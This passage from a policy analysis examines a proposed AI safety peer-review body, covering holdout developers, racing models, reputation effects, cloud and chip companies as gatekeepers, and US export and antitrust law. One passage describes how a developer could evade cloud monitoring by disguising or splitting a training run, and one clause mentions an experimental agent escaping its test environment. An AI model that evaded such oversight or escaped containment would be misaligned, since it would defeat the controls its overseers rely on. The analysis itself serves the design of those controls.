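A developer's decision to join or stay out also depends on what the others do. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem among countries, which no world government can force to cut pollution. He called an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

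A simple version of his model has ten identical developers. Each unit of safety effort by any developer is worth $1 million to each of the ten. Effort gets more expensive as a developer does more of it. Doing *q* units costs $*q*²/2 million in total, so one unit costs $0.5 million, two cost $2 million and three cost $4.5 million. A developer acting alone will do one unit, because a second would cost it another $1.5 million and bring it only $1 million in benefit. Members of a coalition also count the benefit to each other, so in a coalition of three, each does three units.

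| Members | Effort by each member | Total effort by all ten | Net gain per member, $ million | Net gain per outsider, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A coalition of three is stable because no one gains by leaving or joining. A member that leaves gets $11.5 million, the same as it got inside, while an outsider that joins gets $14 million instead of $15.5 million. Yet if all ten joined, each would get $50 million. Barrett found that, generally, large coalitions tend to be stable only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

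The match with SAFA's three founders is a coincidence. Real developers differ in size, how much they fear an accident, and how much they would gain from a reputation for safety. The model is useful for showing that outsiders do better than members, because they benefit from the members' extra effort without paying for it. This advantage grows with the coalition. A penalty of just over $1.5 million would bring in the fourth developer, but keeping the tenth from leaving a full coalition would take a penalty of $31.5 million.

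A modest agreement is much easier to sustain. If all ten agreed to do two units each, every developer would gain $18 million. One that left would gain $18.5 million, so a penalty of slightly over $0.5 million would keep everyone in. All ten would be better off than with the deep coalition of three. But the agreement has to require more than the one unit companies already do, or they would sign it and nothing would change. The White House accord could become useful if its signatories kept tightening it, as they began to do on 3 December.

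The founders of a body could also make their commitments conditional, so that nobody has to do anything until enough developers have joined. Every developer would then know that its refusal could keep the agreement from taking effect. But the threat to abandon the agreement is hard to believe. If nine of the ten had joined and the last refused, the nine would gain $41.5 million each by carrying on and only $9.5 million each by giving up. The last developer could therefore stay out and expect the others to carry on.

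A penalty is believable only if somebody would be willing to impose it. INPO could rely on the insurers, and the NASD could rely on the law. SAFA's founders have so far announced no penalty for staying out or leaving.

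## How much assurance is lost when a developer stays out?

With no penalty for staying out, SAFA will probably start with at least one highly capable developer outside it. Nobody would have reviewed the risk from that developer. Competition from it could also lead members to hurry, attackers could use its models to avoid the members' safeguards, and a serious accident there could turn the public against every AI company.

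### The risk that stays outside

In an invented example, five member developers each have a 1 per cent chance of a severe accident in any year, and a sixth developer, which has stayed out, has a 3 per cent chance. If an accident at one developer doesn't make an accident at another more or less likely, the chance of a year with no accident is 0.99⁵ × 0.97, or about 92.2 per cent. The chance of at least one accident is therefore about 7.8 per cent.

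If reviews halve each member's risk, the chance of at least one accident falls by only 30 per cent, to about 5.4 per cent (1 − 0.995⁵ × 0.97). Even if reviews removed the members' risk altogether, the holdout's 3 per cent would remain.

The size of the cut depends heavily on the holdout:

| Holdout's yearly risk | Members' share of all risk | Chance of an accident, no reviews | Chance of an accident, members reviewed | Cut |
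|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 96% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 48% |
| 1% | 83% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 41% |
| 3% | 63% | 7.8% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 5% | 50% | 9.7% | 7.4% | 24% |
| 10% | 33% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 15% |

Five of the six developers are members in every row, so coverage by number of firms is always 83 per cent. The members' share of total risk ranges from 96 per cent down to 33, so a body that advertised "five of the six leading developers" could be in any of these rows. The reviews halve the members' risk, so they cut total risk by roughly half the members' share of it.

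Recruiting a dangerous holdout can therefore reduce the total risk more than reviewing the members more strictly. If the holdout with a 3 per cent risk joined and reviews halved its risk too, the total would fall to 3.9 per cent. To reach the same total without the holdout, the five members would each have to cut their own risk from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

The public loses assurance even if the holdout is safe. If nobody outside the company knows whether its yearly risk is closer to 1 or 10 per cent, the total yearly risk after reviews could be anywhere from 3.5 to 12.2 per cent, and more reviews of the members won't narrow that range.

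The halving is a guess, since nobody has measured how much a review lowers an AI developer's risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the top could they rule out serious deception. Nobody achieves more than the lowest level today, and the top two aren't yet feasible. A developer that stays out now therefore withholds less assurance than it would if auditors had better methods.

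Real accidents may not be independent either. Developers that hire the same testing contractor, or train with the same flawed technique, could fail for the same reason. If reviewers found the fault at a member, their discovery might also protect the holdout, provided somebody passed on the warning.

### Members that wait while a rival doesn't

The calculation also leaves out competition. Under the plan Hassabis published in July, developers would submit models for review up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States (Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, 2026). During the voluntary stage, a holdout with an equally good model could sell it for up to a month while a member waited. The member might then press for a shorter review, or leave.

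*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing.

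Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races the chance of disaster rises by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. In either case the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

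With *μ* set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this kind of race, disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams and the enmity between them grow. Knowing who is ahead also raises the risk, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front. This is a problem for peer review, since an engineer who spends two weeks at a competitor will learn roughly how good its next model is. Reviewers would do better to bring back methods for containing a model than information about what it can do.

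Armstrong and colleagues' model has no agreements, but one is easy to add to the race between two teams in which *μ* and *e* are both 1 and neither team knows anyone's capabilities. Suppose one team is a member that commits to complete safety, and the other is a holdout that knows this. If the holdout chooses safety level *s*, it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2. It does best by maximising *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which puts *s* at about 0.82. The holdout then wins two races in three, but the chance of disaster is about 12 per cent, down from 50 per cent without the commitment, partly because the holdout no longer has to cut corners to keep up with a rival that is doing the same.

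The member would be tempted to cheat, because secretly lowering its safety level to about 0.70 while the holdout stayed at 0.82 would raise its expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.43. An outside review could prevent this, and publishing the result would give the holdout a reason to believe the member's commitment. On these assumptions, reviewing only one of two competitors is still quite useful.

However, none of these percentages is a forecast. Some assumptions make the holdout more cautious than a real company may be. It judges the danger correctly and, with enmity at 1, considers a disaster exactly as bad as losing. A company that thought disaster unlikely would take more risk. Other assumptions exaggerate the competition, because real AI companies release new models every few months and the runner-up still makes money.

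Competition could also raise the holdout's risk, if members' customers moved to it and left it with more users than it could monitor. In the example with six developers, a rise in the holdout's yearly risk from 3 per cent to 5.4 per cent would cancel out the benefit of the reviews.

### How long a member's safeguards last

A safeguard against misuse works only while attackers have no equally good alternative. If a closed holdout releases a comparable model without safeguards on the same day as a member, the member's filters hardly slow an attacker down. If the nearest alternative is an open-weight model, which typically runs three to seven months behind, the filters delay an attacker by about that long.

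The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose a new model can exploit a type of software flaw, and defenders, once they have the model, would need twelve months to fix the flaw everywhere.

| What the member does | When an unguarded rival appears | Months in which attackers have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without safeguards | – | 12 |
| Releases it with safeguards | Same day | 12 |
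| Releases it with safeguards | 4 months later | 8 |
| Also gives defenders the model 2 months before release | Same day | 10 |
| Also gives defenders the model 2 months before release | 4 months later | 6 |

Giving defenders early access helps no matter how fast the holdout is, so a review body with a strong rival outside it should make early access a high priority. But a few months of early access would achieve much less against a new pathogen if a vaccine took years to develop.

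A review that delays a member's release can also shorten this time. If the holdout is developing its model independently, delaying the member by a month shortens the time between the two releases by a month. If the holdout is waiting to distil the member's model, its release will be delayed too.

This limit applies only to misuse. A member that keeps an experimental agent from escaping its test environment, or keeps a thief from taking its model weights, has prevented that incident regardless of what its rivals release later.

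### A reputation shared with outsiders

In 2002 the business researchers Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued that the firms in an industry can share a "reputation commons". Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that this commons arises when one firm's conduct changes how people judge the others, and that it doesn't exist if people can judge each firm separately.

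Studies of share prices have found that one company's fault can hurt its rivals. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of fifty rivals fell by 1 per cent as a group. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company with the fault. Governments sometimes can't tell which firms are at fault. American officials couldn't work out which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so they charged every chemical producer for the clean-up.

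If reviews make the public more confident in AI companies generally, a developer that stays out can gain customers without being reviewed. An accident at that developer can then damage the confidence that the members' reviews built. After BP's oil spill in 2010, a market-research firm's index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 per cent, according to Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*.

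After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, the chemical industry tried to repair its reputation. In 1989 its American trade association began Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Barnett and King found that accidents at one American chemical firm harmed the others more after the industry's crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory programme. Accidents at participating firms, in particular, seemed to do less damage to the rest of the industry.

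Yet a 2000 study by King and Lenox, which Yue and Ingram cite, found that Responsible Care hadn't reduced its members' pollution. The two findings are compatible, since one concerns accidents and the other pollution. Together they suggest that a programme can protect an industry's reputation without making its members any cleaner. SAFA's founders could likewise gain public trust without giving the public any assurance.

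In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists what the better programmes have in common. Campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, impartial outsiders often check compliance, and members have a forum for changing the rules. SAFA's plan to accredit auditors would help with the checking.

Members can also make it easier for others to distinguish them from outsiders. Yue and Ingram argue that the New York Clearing House Association, a group of banks, limited the spread of fear in financial panics partly because it could inspect, punish and exclude banks, which kept reckless ones from benefiting from the others' reputation. A review body for AI could publish a list of its members and the date of each one's last review. That might help customers who compare suppliers, but it probably wouldn't sway the public just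 after news of an AI disaster.

### Does staying out show that a developer is unsafe?

If a safe developer could prove its safety by joining, people might reasonably suspect any developer that stayed out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this logic in separate 1981 papers, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News*, for sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it to a buyer.

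Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a free review would reveal a developer's score to everyone. Customers value a reviewed developer at its score and an unreviewed one at the average score of all the unreviewed. If nobody had a review, customers would value every developer at 50, and those above 50 would gain by getting one. The average of those left would then be 25, so every developer above 25 would want a review too. This continues until only the worst developers have any reason to go without a review. Economists call this unravelling, and by the end of it customers learn as much from a missing review as from a bad one.

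Fewer developers join if reviews are burdensome. Suppose the burden of a review is equivalent to losing 20 points on the scale. A developer with a score of 40 would be left with 20 after a review. Without one, customers would value it at the average of everyone from 0 to 40, which is also 20. Developers below 40 therefore stay out, and customers can't tell the one at 38 from the one at 3. If the burden is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays out, and at 50 or more nobody joins. For an AI developer, the burden could include delay and lost secrets.

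Unravelling also stops if some developers aren't allowed to join. Suppose reviews are free, but the body turns away three developers in ten for reasons unrelated to safety, such as publishing their weights. The average safety score of unreviewed developers would settle at about 35, because the group includes safe companies that the body refused. Any eligible developer with a score below 35 then looks safer by staying out than by being reviewed. So a body that excludes competitors also helps unsafe companies that could have joined to conceal their scores.

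The argument also depends on customers seeing the results. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, and if an AI body did the same, customers would learn little from a developer's membership except that it was willing to be examined.

Meta may never have been offered a place in SAFA's first round, so it would be unfair to treat its absence as evidence that its models are dangerous. Developers outside SAFA can still face outside scrutiny. Channel NewsAsia reported that Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also agreed to hire external auditors under the White House accord.

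SAFA could make a developer's absence more informative by admitting any developer that accepts its terms, keeping reviews quick and protecting trade secrets. It could also accept an equivalent review by another body, and publish the reasons given by any developer that declines both kinds of review. A refusal still wouldn't prove that anything was wrong, but customers and governments would have better reason to ask questions.

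### What a partial body is still worth

A peer-review body still reduces its members' risk when an important developer stays out. In the six-developer example, the 30 per cent cut amounts to preventing about one severe accident every 40 years. That would matter a great deal if an accident could kill thousands of people.

Holdouts can also learn from the members' methods. If the body published its tests and its advice on containing models, and the holdout used them to cut its yearly risk from 3 per cent to 2, the chance of an accident anywhere would fall to 4.4 per cent, and the total reduction in that chance would grow from 30 per cent to 43. Holdouts would have to choose to use the material, since nobody would check. In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King makes a related case for voluntary regulation despite its flaws, arguing that "firms can regulate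 where nations cannot" because they operate across borders.

A written standard could also matter in court. In an American negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable. Someone injured by a holdout's model could point to a precaution that all SAFA members take and the holdout skipped.

The holdout couldn't defend itself simply by showing that other companies skipped the precaution too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm. The court found the company careless for not having working radios on its tugs to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug companies supplied them.

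A weak standard could do harm in court, because a member might cite the standard as evidence that it had been careful enough. A lawsuit also comes after the injury, and the victim has to show that the missing precaution caused it. A lawsuit would be little use against an anonymous attacker with a downloaded model, or a foreign developer with no assets in the United States to seize.

People may also assume that a peer-review body covers every developer when it doesn't. 李 reports that someone involved with the Frontier Model Forum thinks groups like SAFA won't necessarily solve the problems of governing AI, and that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution. If SAFA's launch persuaded Congress that it no longer needed to act, the public could end up with less assurance than before. The founders could reduce this danger by naming the developers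 they haven't reviewed each time they report a good result.

### Do members of an industry body behave better?

The best evidence from the AI industry itself is about the Frontier Model Forum. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had made public by the end of 2024. Two team members scored every answer independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

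The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies.

Members' higher scores may not be a result of joining, because companies weren't assigned to the Forum at random. It admits only developers that can already show safety work, so its members would probably have scored well without it. Most are also large companies that build frontier models, and the commitments suit them better than they suit Adobe or Salesforce. Amazon and Meta joined only in May 2024, so much of the work that earned them points may predate their membership.

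Six of the Forum's members were also among the first seven companies to sign, in July 2023. Those seven averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Inflection, the only one of the first seven outside the Forum, scored 37 per cent. This is weak evidence that Forum membership explains the higher scores, because Inflection is only one company and Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in 2024.

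The scoring itself helped members slightly. For at least Amazon and Anthropic, the scorers accepted Forum membership as evidence of sharing information with others, which counted towards two of the 30 questions. That could account for at most 7 points of the 34-point gap.

A high score also shows only that a company published evidence. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it. Meta, a Forum member, scored zero on protecting model weights, but it may have protections it hasn't published rather than poor ones.

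The Forum may still have helped. Wang and colleagues note that it publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. To find out, researchers would need each company's scores from before and after it joined, and scores over the same period for similar companies that didn't join. They could now reconstruct the Forum's baseline only from old documents. They could still collect one for SAFA by scoring the founders and the likely holdouts on the same questions before the first review.

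## Should cloud and chip companies be members, gatekeepers or both?

A developer can ignore SAFA, but it can't train a large model without chips, and only a few companies can supply enough of them. A review body could ask those companies to deal only with developers that have passed a review. That would give holdouts a reason to join, which SAFA's founders haven't yet offered. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared three schemes for enforcing security standards on AI developers in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They judged that industry-run certification gave companies the weakest incentive to take part, because a company that stays out risks little except its reputation.

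*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early account of how cloud companies could act as gatekeepers. It proposes that governments require compute providers to check on AI developers, much as banks check their customers for money laundering. A private body could use the same methods to enforce membership. Providers could also join the body, which would be useful even if they never turned a customer away.

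### What reviewers need from a cloud company

A developer and the cloud company it rents computing power from share the job of protecting the model. According to Heim and colleagues, the cloud company usually guards the building, maintains the hardware and defends the network. The developer decides which of its staff can log in and protects the data its programs produce. A reviewer who visited only the developer would miss the cloud company's safeguards.

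A review of developers alone would miss the cloud provider's share of security, which also needs checking. Heim and colleagues thought that a careful developer using a careful provider was probably safe from opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from state-backed hackers. Several developers may also use the same provider, so a flaw in its security can expose all of them.

Cloud companies also hold records that reviewers could compare with what a developer tells them. A provider's bills show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. If a developer says it trained one large model last spring and the bills show enough chip time for three, the reviewers could ask how it used the rest. After an accident, the same records could help investigators trace which company ran the system that caused it.

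### Who has money in whom

Google trains its own models, designs AI chips, rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic. Amazon also builds models and owns part of Anthropic. Microsoft builds models and owns part of OpenAI. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic.

Suppose SAFA's members were its three founders plus Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic failed a review. None of the other five members would be a suitable judge, because four would be investors in Anthropic and the fifth, OpenAI, would be one of its closest competitors.

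Nvidia gains from having many developers to sell chips to, so it could usefully oppose criteria written to keep small companies out. But it has also resisted limits on its sales. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies priority over China in buying AI chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. A chip company with a vote in a review body would have the same reason to oppose a rule that would lose it customers.

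### Full member, supplier or outsider

| | Full member | Non-voting supplier | Outside the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reviewers inspect its data centres? | Yes | Yes | Only if a developer's contract allows it |
| Does it get warnings about incidents? | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| Does it vote on criteria and thresholds? | Yes | No | No |
| Main weakness | It may be judging its own customers and investments | It takes on duties and gets little say | Small developers may not be able to negotiate access |

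If providers stayed outside the body, each developer would have to arrange for reviewers to inspect its provider, much as offshore operators are responsible for their drilling contractors. A large laboratory that spends billions on computing could insist on this, but a start-up probably couldn't. And if reviewers found a flaw in a data centre, nobody would have a duty to tell the provider's other customers.

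A non-voting class like INPO's supplier programme would work better for companies such as CoreWeave, which mainly rents out chips. They could comment on criteria that affect data centres, open their sites to reviewers and receive warnings. They wouldn't vote on which developers need a review or which ones pass.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft need different treatment because they also build models. A body that treated Google only as a supplier would leave out a frontier developer. It would be better to classify each company's activities separately. Google's model-building would come under the rules for full members and its cloud business under the rules for suppliers, but the company would have only one vote. Nvidia's chip business would also come under the supplier rules, but Nvidia publishes open-weight models too, and any that crossed the body's threshold would need the same review as another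 developer's.

No company should vote on a case that involves its own customer or investment. In the Anthropic example, that rule would leave only OpenAI eligible to vote, so people from outside the industry would have to decide individual cases.

The body would also need confidentiality rules. If a start-up books tens of thousands of chips from Google's cloud, Google's model-builders could use that information to work out when the start-up's next model is coming. The cloud staff would have to keep the booking confidential, and they wouldn't need to know what reviewers had found at the start-up. SAFA's founders could still adopt rules like these.

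### How a condition of access would work

An earlier section invented a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At the chip speed and price used there, that takes 40,000 chips for nearly five months and costs about $280 million. If the start-up rented those chips from a cloud company that required membership, the check might go like this:

1. The cloud company establishes who the start-up is, who owns it and who is paying. Very few customers want 40,000 chips, so it can afford to investigate each one thoroughly.
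2. It asks what the chips are for, and the start-up declares a large training run. Once the run begins, the cloud company compares that declaration with how the chips behave.
3. It looks up the start-up in the review body's register. The register needs to show only whether a developer's review is current, not what the reviewers found.
4. If the start-up has no current review, the cloud company withholds the large cluster but goes on selling it storage and smaller services. If it discovers during the run that the start-up lied, it can cut the number of chips or suspend the run.
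5. The start-up can appeal to people who work neither for the cloud company nor for a rival developer.

A newcomer would have no model to test yet, so its first review would have to cover its plans for securing and supervising the training run. The body would also have to offer that review promptly, because a year-long waiting list would in effect prevent a start-up from training.

At $2 per chip-hour, 40,000 idle chips cost $1.9 million a day, so a wrongful suspension that took two weeks to appeal would cost the start-up about $27 million if it had to keep paying for them. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a pause needn't destroy much work. Still, it would be fairer to let a run continue during an appeal unless there was an immediate danger. Heim and colleagues suggest milder penalties that a provider could use first, such as fining a customer or reducing the number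 of chips it can use.

### What a provider can and cannot see

A cloud company can't normally read its customers' code or data, and customers wouldn't accept that access if it were possible. But the company can still learn a lot about its customers without it.

| What the gate needs to know | Can the provider find out? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Usually, with effort | Company records, owners, payments |
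| The most computing it could have used | Yes | Number of chips multiplied by hours |
| Whether it is training a large model | Probably | Power use and traffic between chips |
| What data it is training on | No | It would need to see the data |
| Whether it ran its safety tests | No | It would need to see the code |

A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software distinguished between AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They warn that the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, so real customers' jobs would be harder to classify.

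Software that classifies each customer correctly 95 per cent of the time could still flag many customers wrongly. Suppose a provider has 200 customers with large clusters, ten of whom are training frontier models. The software would flag nine or ten of those ten, but also nine or ten of the other 190. About half of the flagged customers would not be training frontier models, so the provider should treat a flag as a reason to ask questions rather than to cut anyone off.

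A customer can disguise a training run, usually by making it less efficient. It can also split the run between providers so that none of them sees enough to object. Heim and colleagues thought splitting would be hard, because a threshold just above the best current models would be far below the next generation. If a new model needed ten times as much computing, its developer would have to find more than ten providers.

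That argument is weaker for a run only slightly over the threshold. The start-up could do half its training with one provider, then copy the unfinished model to a second and finish it there, and neither provider would see more than 10²⁶ operations. Providers could partly address this by looking at the rate of computing as well as the total, since a customer renting 40,000 linked chips is worth questioning on the first day. They could also compare records, but that would mean sharing information about their customers with competitors, which has its own antitrust risks.

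Hardware may eventually let a developer prove one fact about a run without revealing anything else. Some AI chips already have a sealed area that could, for example, confirm that the developer had carried out a particular safety test. In 2024, Heim and colleagues said nobody had fully validated this method in commercial use.

### American rules on cloud customers

No US rule requires cloud companies to check whether a developer is safe. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that they verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that were training very large models, but the proposal wouldn't have covered American developers. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement, and the department appears never to have finalised the proposal.

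Since then, Washington has been more concerned with Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control remote use of chips as it controls their export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins noted that the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still a proposal in mid-November, when Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) appeared. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Another bill, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the government, according to *US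 Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Without waiting for Congress, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule on 15 November to stop companies from getting round its chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power.

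That amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the chip speed used earlier, 760 chips would take about ten years to complete the 10²⁶ operations in the American state laws, but they could match the estimated training compute of the open model Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. BIS's limit can therefore affect much smaller training runs than the state laws do.

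Suppliers have to ask a foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns them. If it won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A review body could likewise presume that a customer that won't explain a large booking needs a review.

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers companies that train models for Chinese customers, and data centres that already provide more than the permitted amount have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) states that chips a foreign data centre installed years ago can come under the rule if the data centre starts renting them to a restricted company.

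The rule may not last in this form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and a company could use the agency's earlier positions to challenge the rule in court. BIS had advised that its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out this history. Congress may settle part of the question first. In early December its leaders cleared three chip bills for the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) says one of them would permanently bar China from renting the most advanced chips.

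None of this would bring an American holdout into a review body, because the rule depends on where customers are based, not on how they manage safety. But the rule does make data centres and their suppliers collect the kind of customer records that a safety check would need.

The government has also found such checks hard. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce agents investigated it for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, and that Commerce did not put it on a trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. That should help against smuggling, but someone in another country can still use a chip remotely when it is where it should be.

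### Four developers at the gate

| Developer | Who could refuse it? | Would refusal stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents from a large American cloud | The cloud company | Yes, if other clouds also refused |
| Owns its data centres | Its chip supplier | Not for as long as its existing chips were enough |
| Uses Chinese chips | Nobody under American control | No |
| Adapts a published model | Any cloud company, in theory | Rarely, because the job is too small to notice |

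The condition works best on a start-up that rents its computing power, because the start-up has to request a large cluster months before it has a dangerous model. Reviewers can therefore get involved early.

A developer with its own data centres is its own compute provider, so no independent company sees what it is doing. The body could ask Nvidia to refuse the developer's next order, but the developer could keep using the chips it already had. A company with 100,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Google designs its own chips, so a refusal by Nvidia would affect it even less. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers at such companies and having a regulator inspect their data centres directly.

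This is the most serious gap for SAFA. Meta and xAI own very large data centres, so the condition would least affect two of the American developers that SAFA might most want to recruit.

A Chinese developer that trains on Chinese chips has no American supplier to lose. A strict condition might even encourage other developers to switch to Chinese chips. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, developers may move their work to countries with lighter oversight. They raise the possibility of a club of countries that would get the best chips only if they ran the same checks. That would work only while the United States and its allies stayed ahead in making chips.

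Adapting a published model can take very little computing. A developer that used 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the legal threshold, could finish in a month on 100 chips for about $140,000. To catch such a developer, a cloud company would have to question thousands of ordinary customers. It would learn little from most of them, because the chips would behave much the same whether the customer was making a model better at accounting or removing its safeguards.

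### Running a model after training

Running a model also takes less concentrated computing than training it. Training connects tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange data, whereas a company can run a model on many small groups of chips in different places, each answering different users. Sixteen chips, about 2 per cent of BIS's new limit, might be enough to run a trillion-parameter model. A provider can close a customer's account, but Heim and colleagues found that it couldn't block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

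Even so, a company with millions of users needs many chips to serve them. If it rents those chips, the threat of losing them would matter even after training ends. The provider would have to use that threat carefully, because suspending a popular model would also cut off hospitals or businesses that rely on it. A criminal with a private copy of an open model would need too few chips to attract attention.

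### Why cloud companies can't simply agree to refuse holdouts

If one cloud company turns the start-up away, the start-up can take its $280 million to another. The condition therefore works only if nearly every large provider applies it, and the obvious way to arrange that is an agreement among them. But when companies jointly refuse to deal with someone, American law may treat the refusal as an illegal boycott.

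In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of gas burners, tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners made a ceramic burner that failed the tests twice. The company claimed that its burner was at least as safe as approved ones, that the tests weren't objective, and that its competitors had influenced them. It also claimed that the utilities had agreed not to supply gas for burners without the seal, which made its product almost impossible to sell.

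The lower courts threw the case out because Radiant Burners hadn't shown harm to the general public. The Supreme Court reinstated it, holding that an agreement to refuse to supply gas belonged to a class of conduct so likely to harm competition that a plaintiff didn't have to prove harm to the public. The Court decided only that the company could sue, not whether its accusations were true.

SAFA could look much the same, with computing power in place of gas. A start-up's competitors would help write the test, and cloud companies with stakes in those competitors would refuse to serve the start-up if it failed.

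The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). About a hundred office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest jointly owned a wholesaler and shared its profits. They expelled one shop without a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal, because joint buying can make small shops more competitive. The expelled shop would first have to show that the wholesaler had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed. The lack of a hearing didn't by itself violate antitrust law.

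This helps a review body that only expels members or rejects applicants, because a developer without SAFA's approval could still train and sell models. It helps cloud companies acting together much less, because few companies can supply 40,000 linked chips and a frontier developer can't compete without those chips.

A cloud company takes less legal risk by acting alone, because American law generally lets a business choose its customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could put safety conditions in their own terms of service. If each provider decided independently, there would be no agreement to challenge in court. A provider with great market power could still face legal trouble if it used such a condition to protect its own models.

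### What American authorities said in 2026

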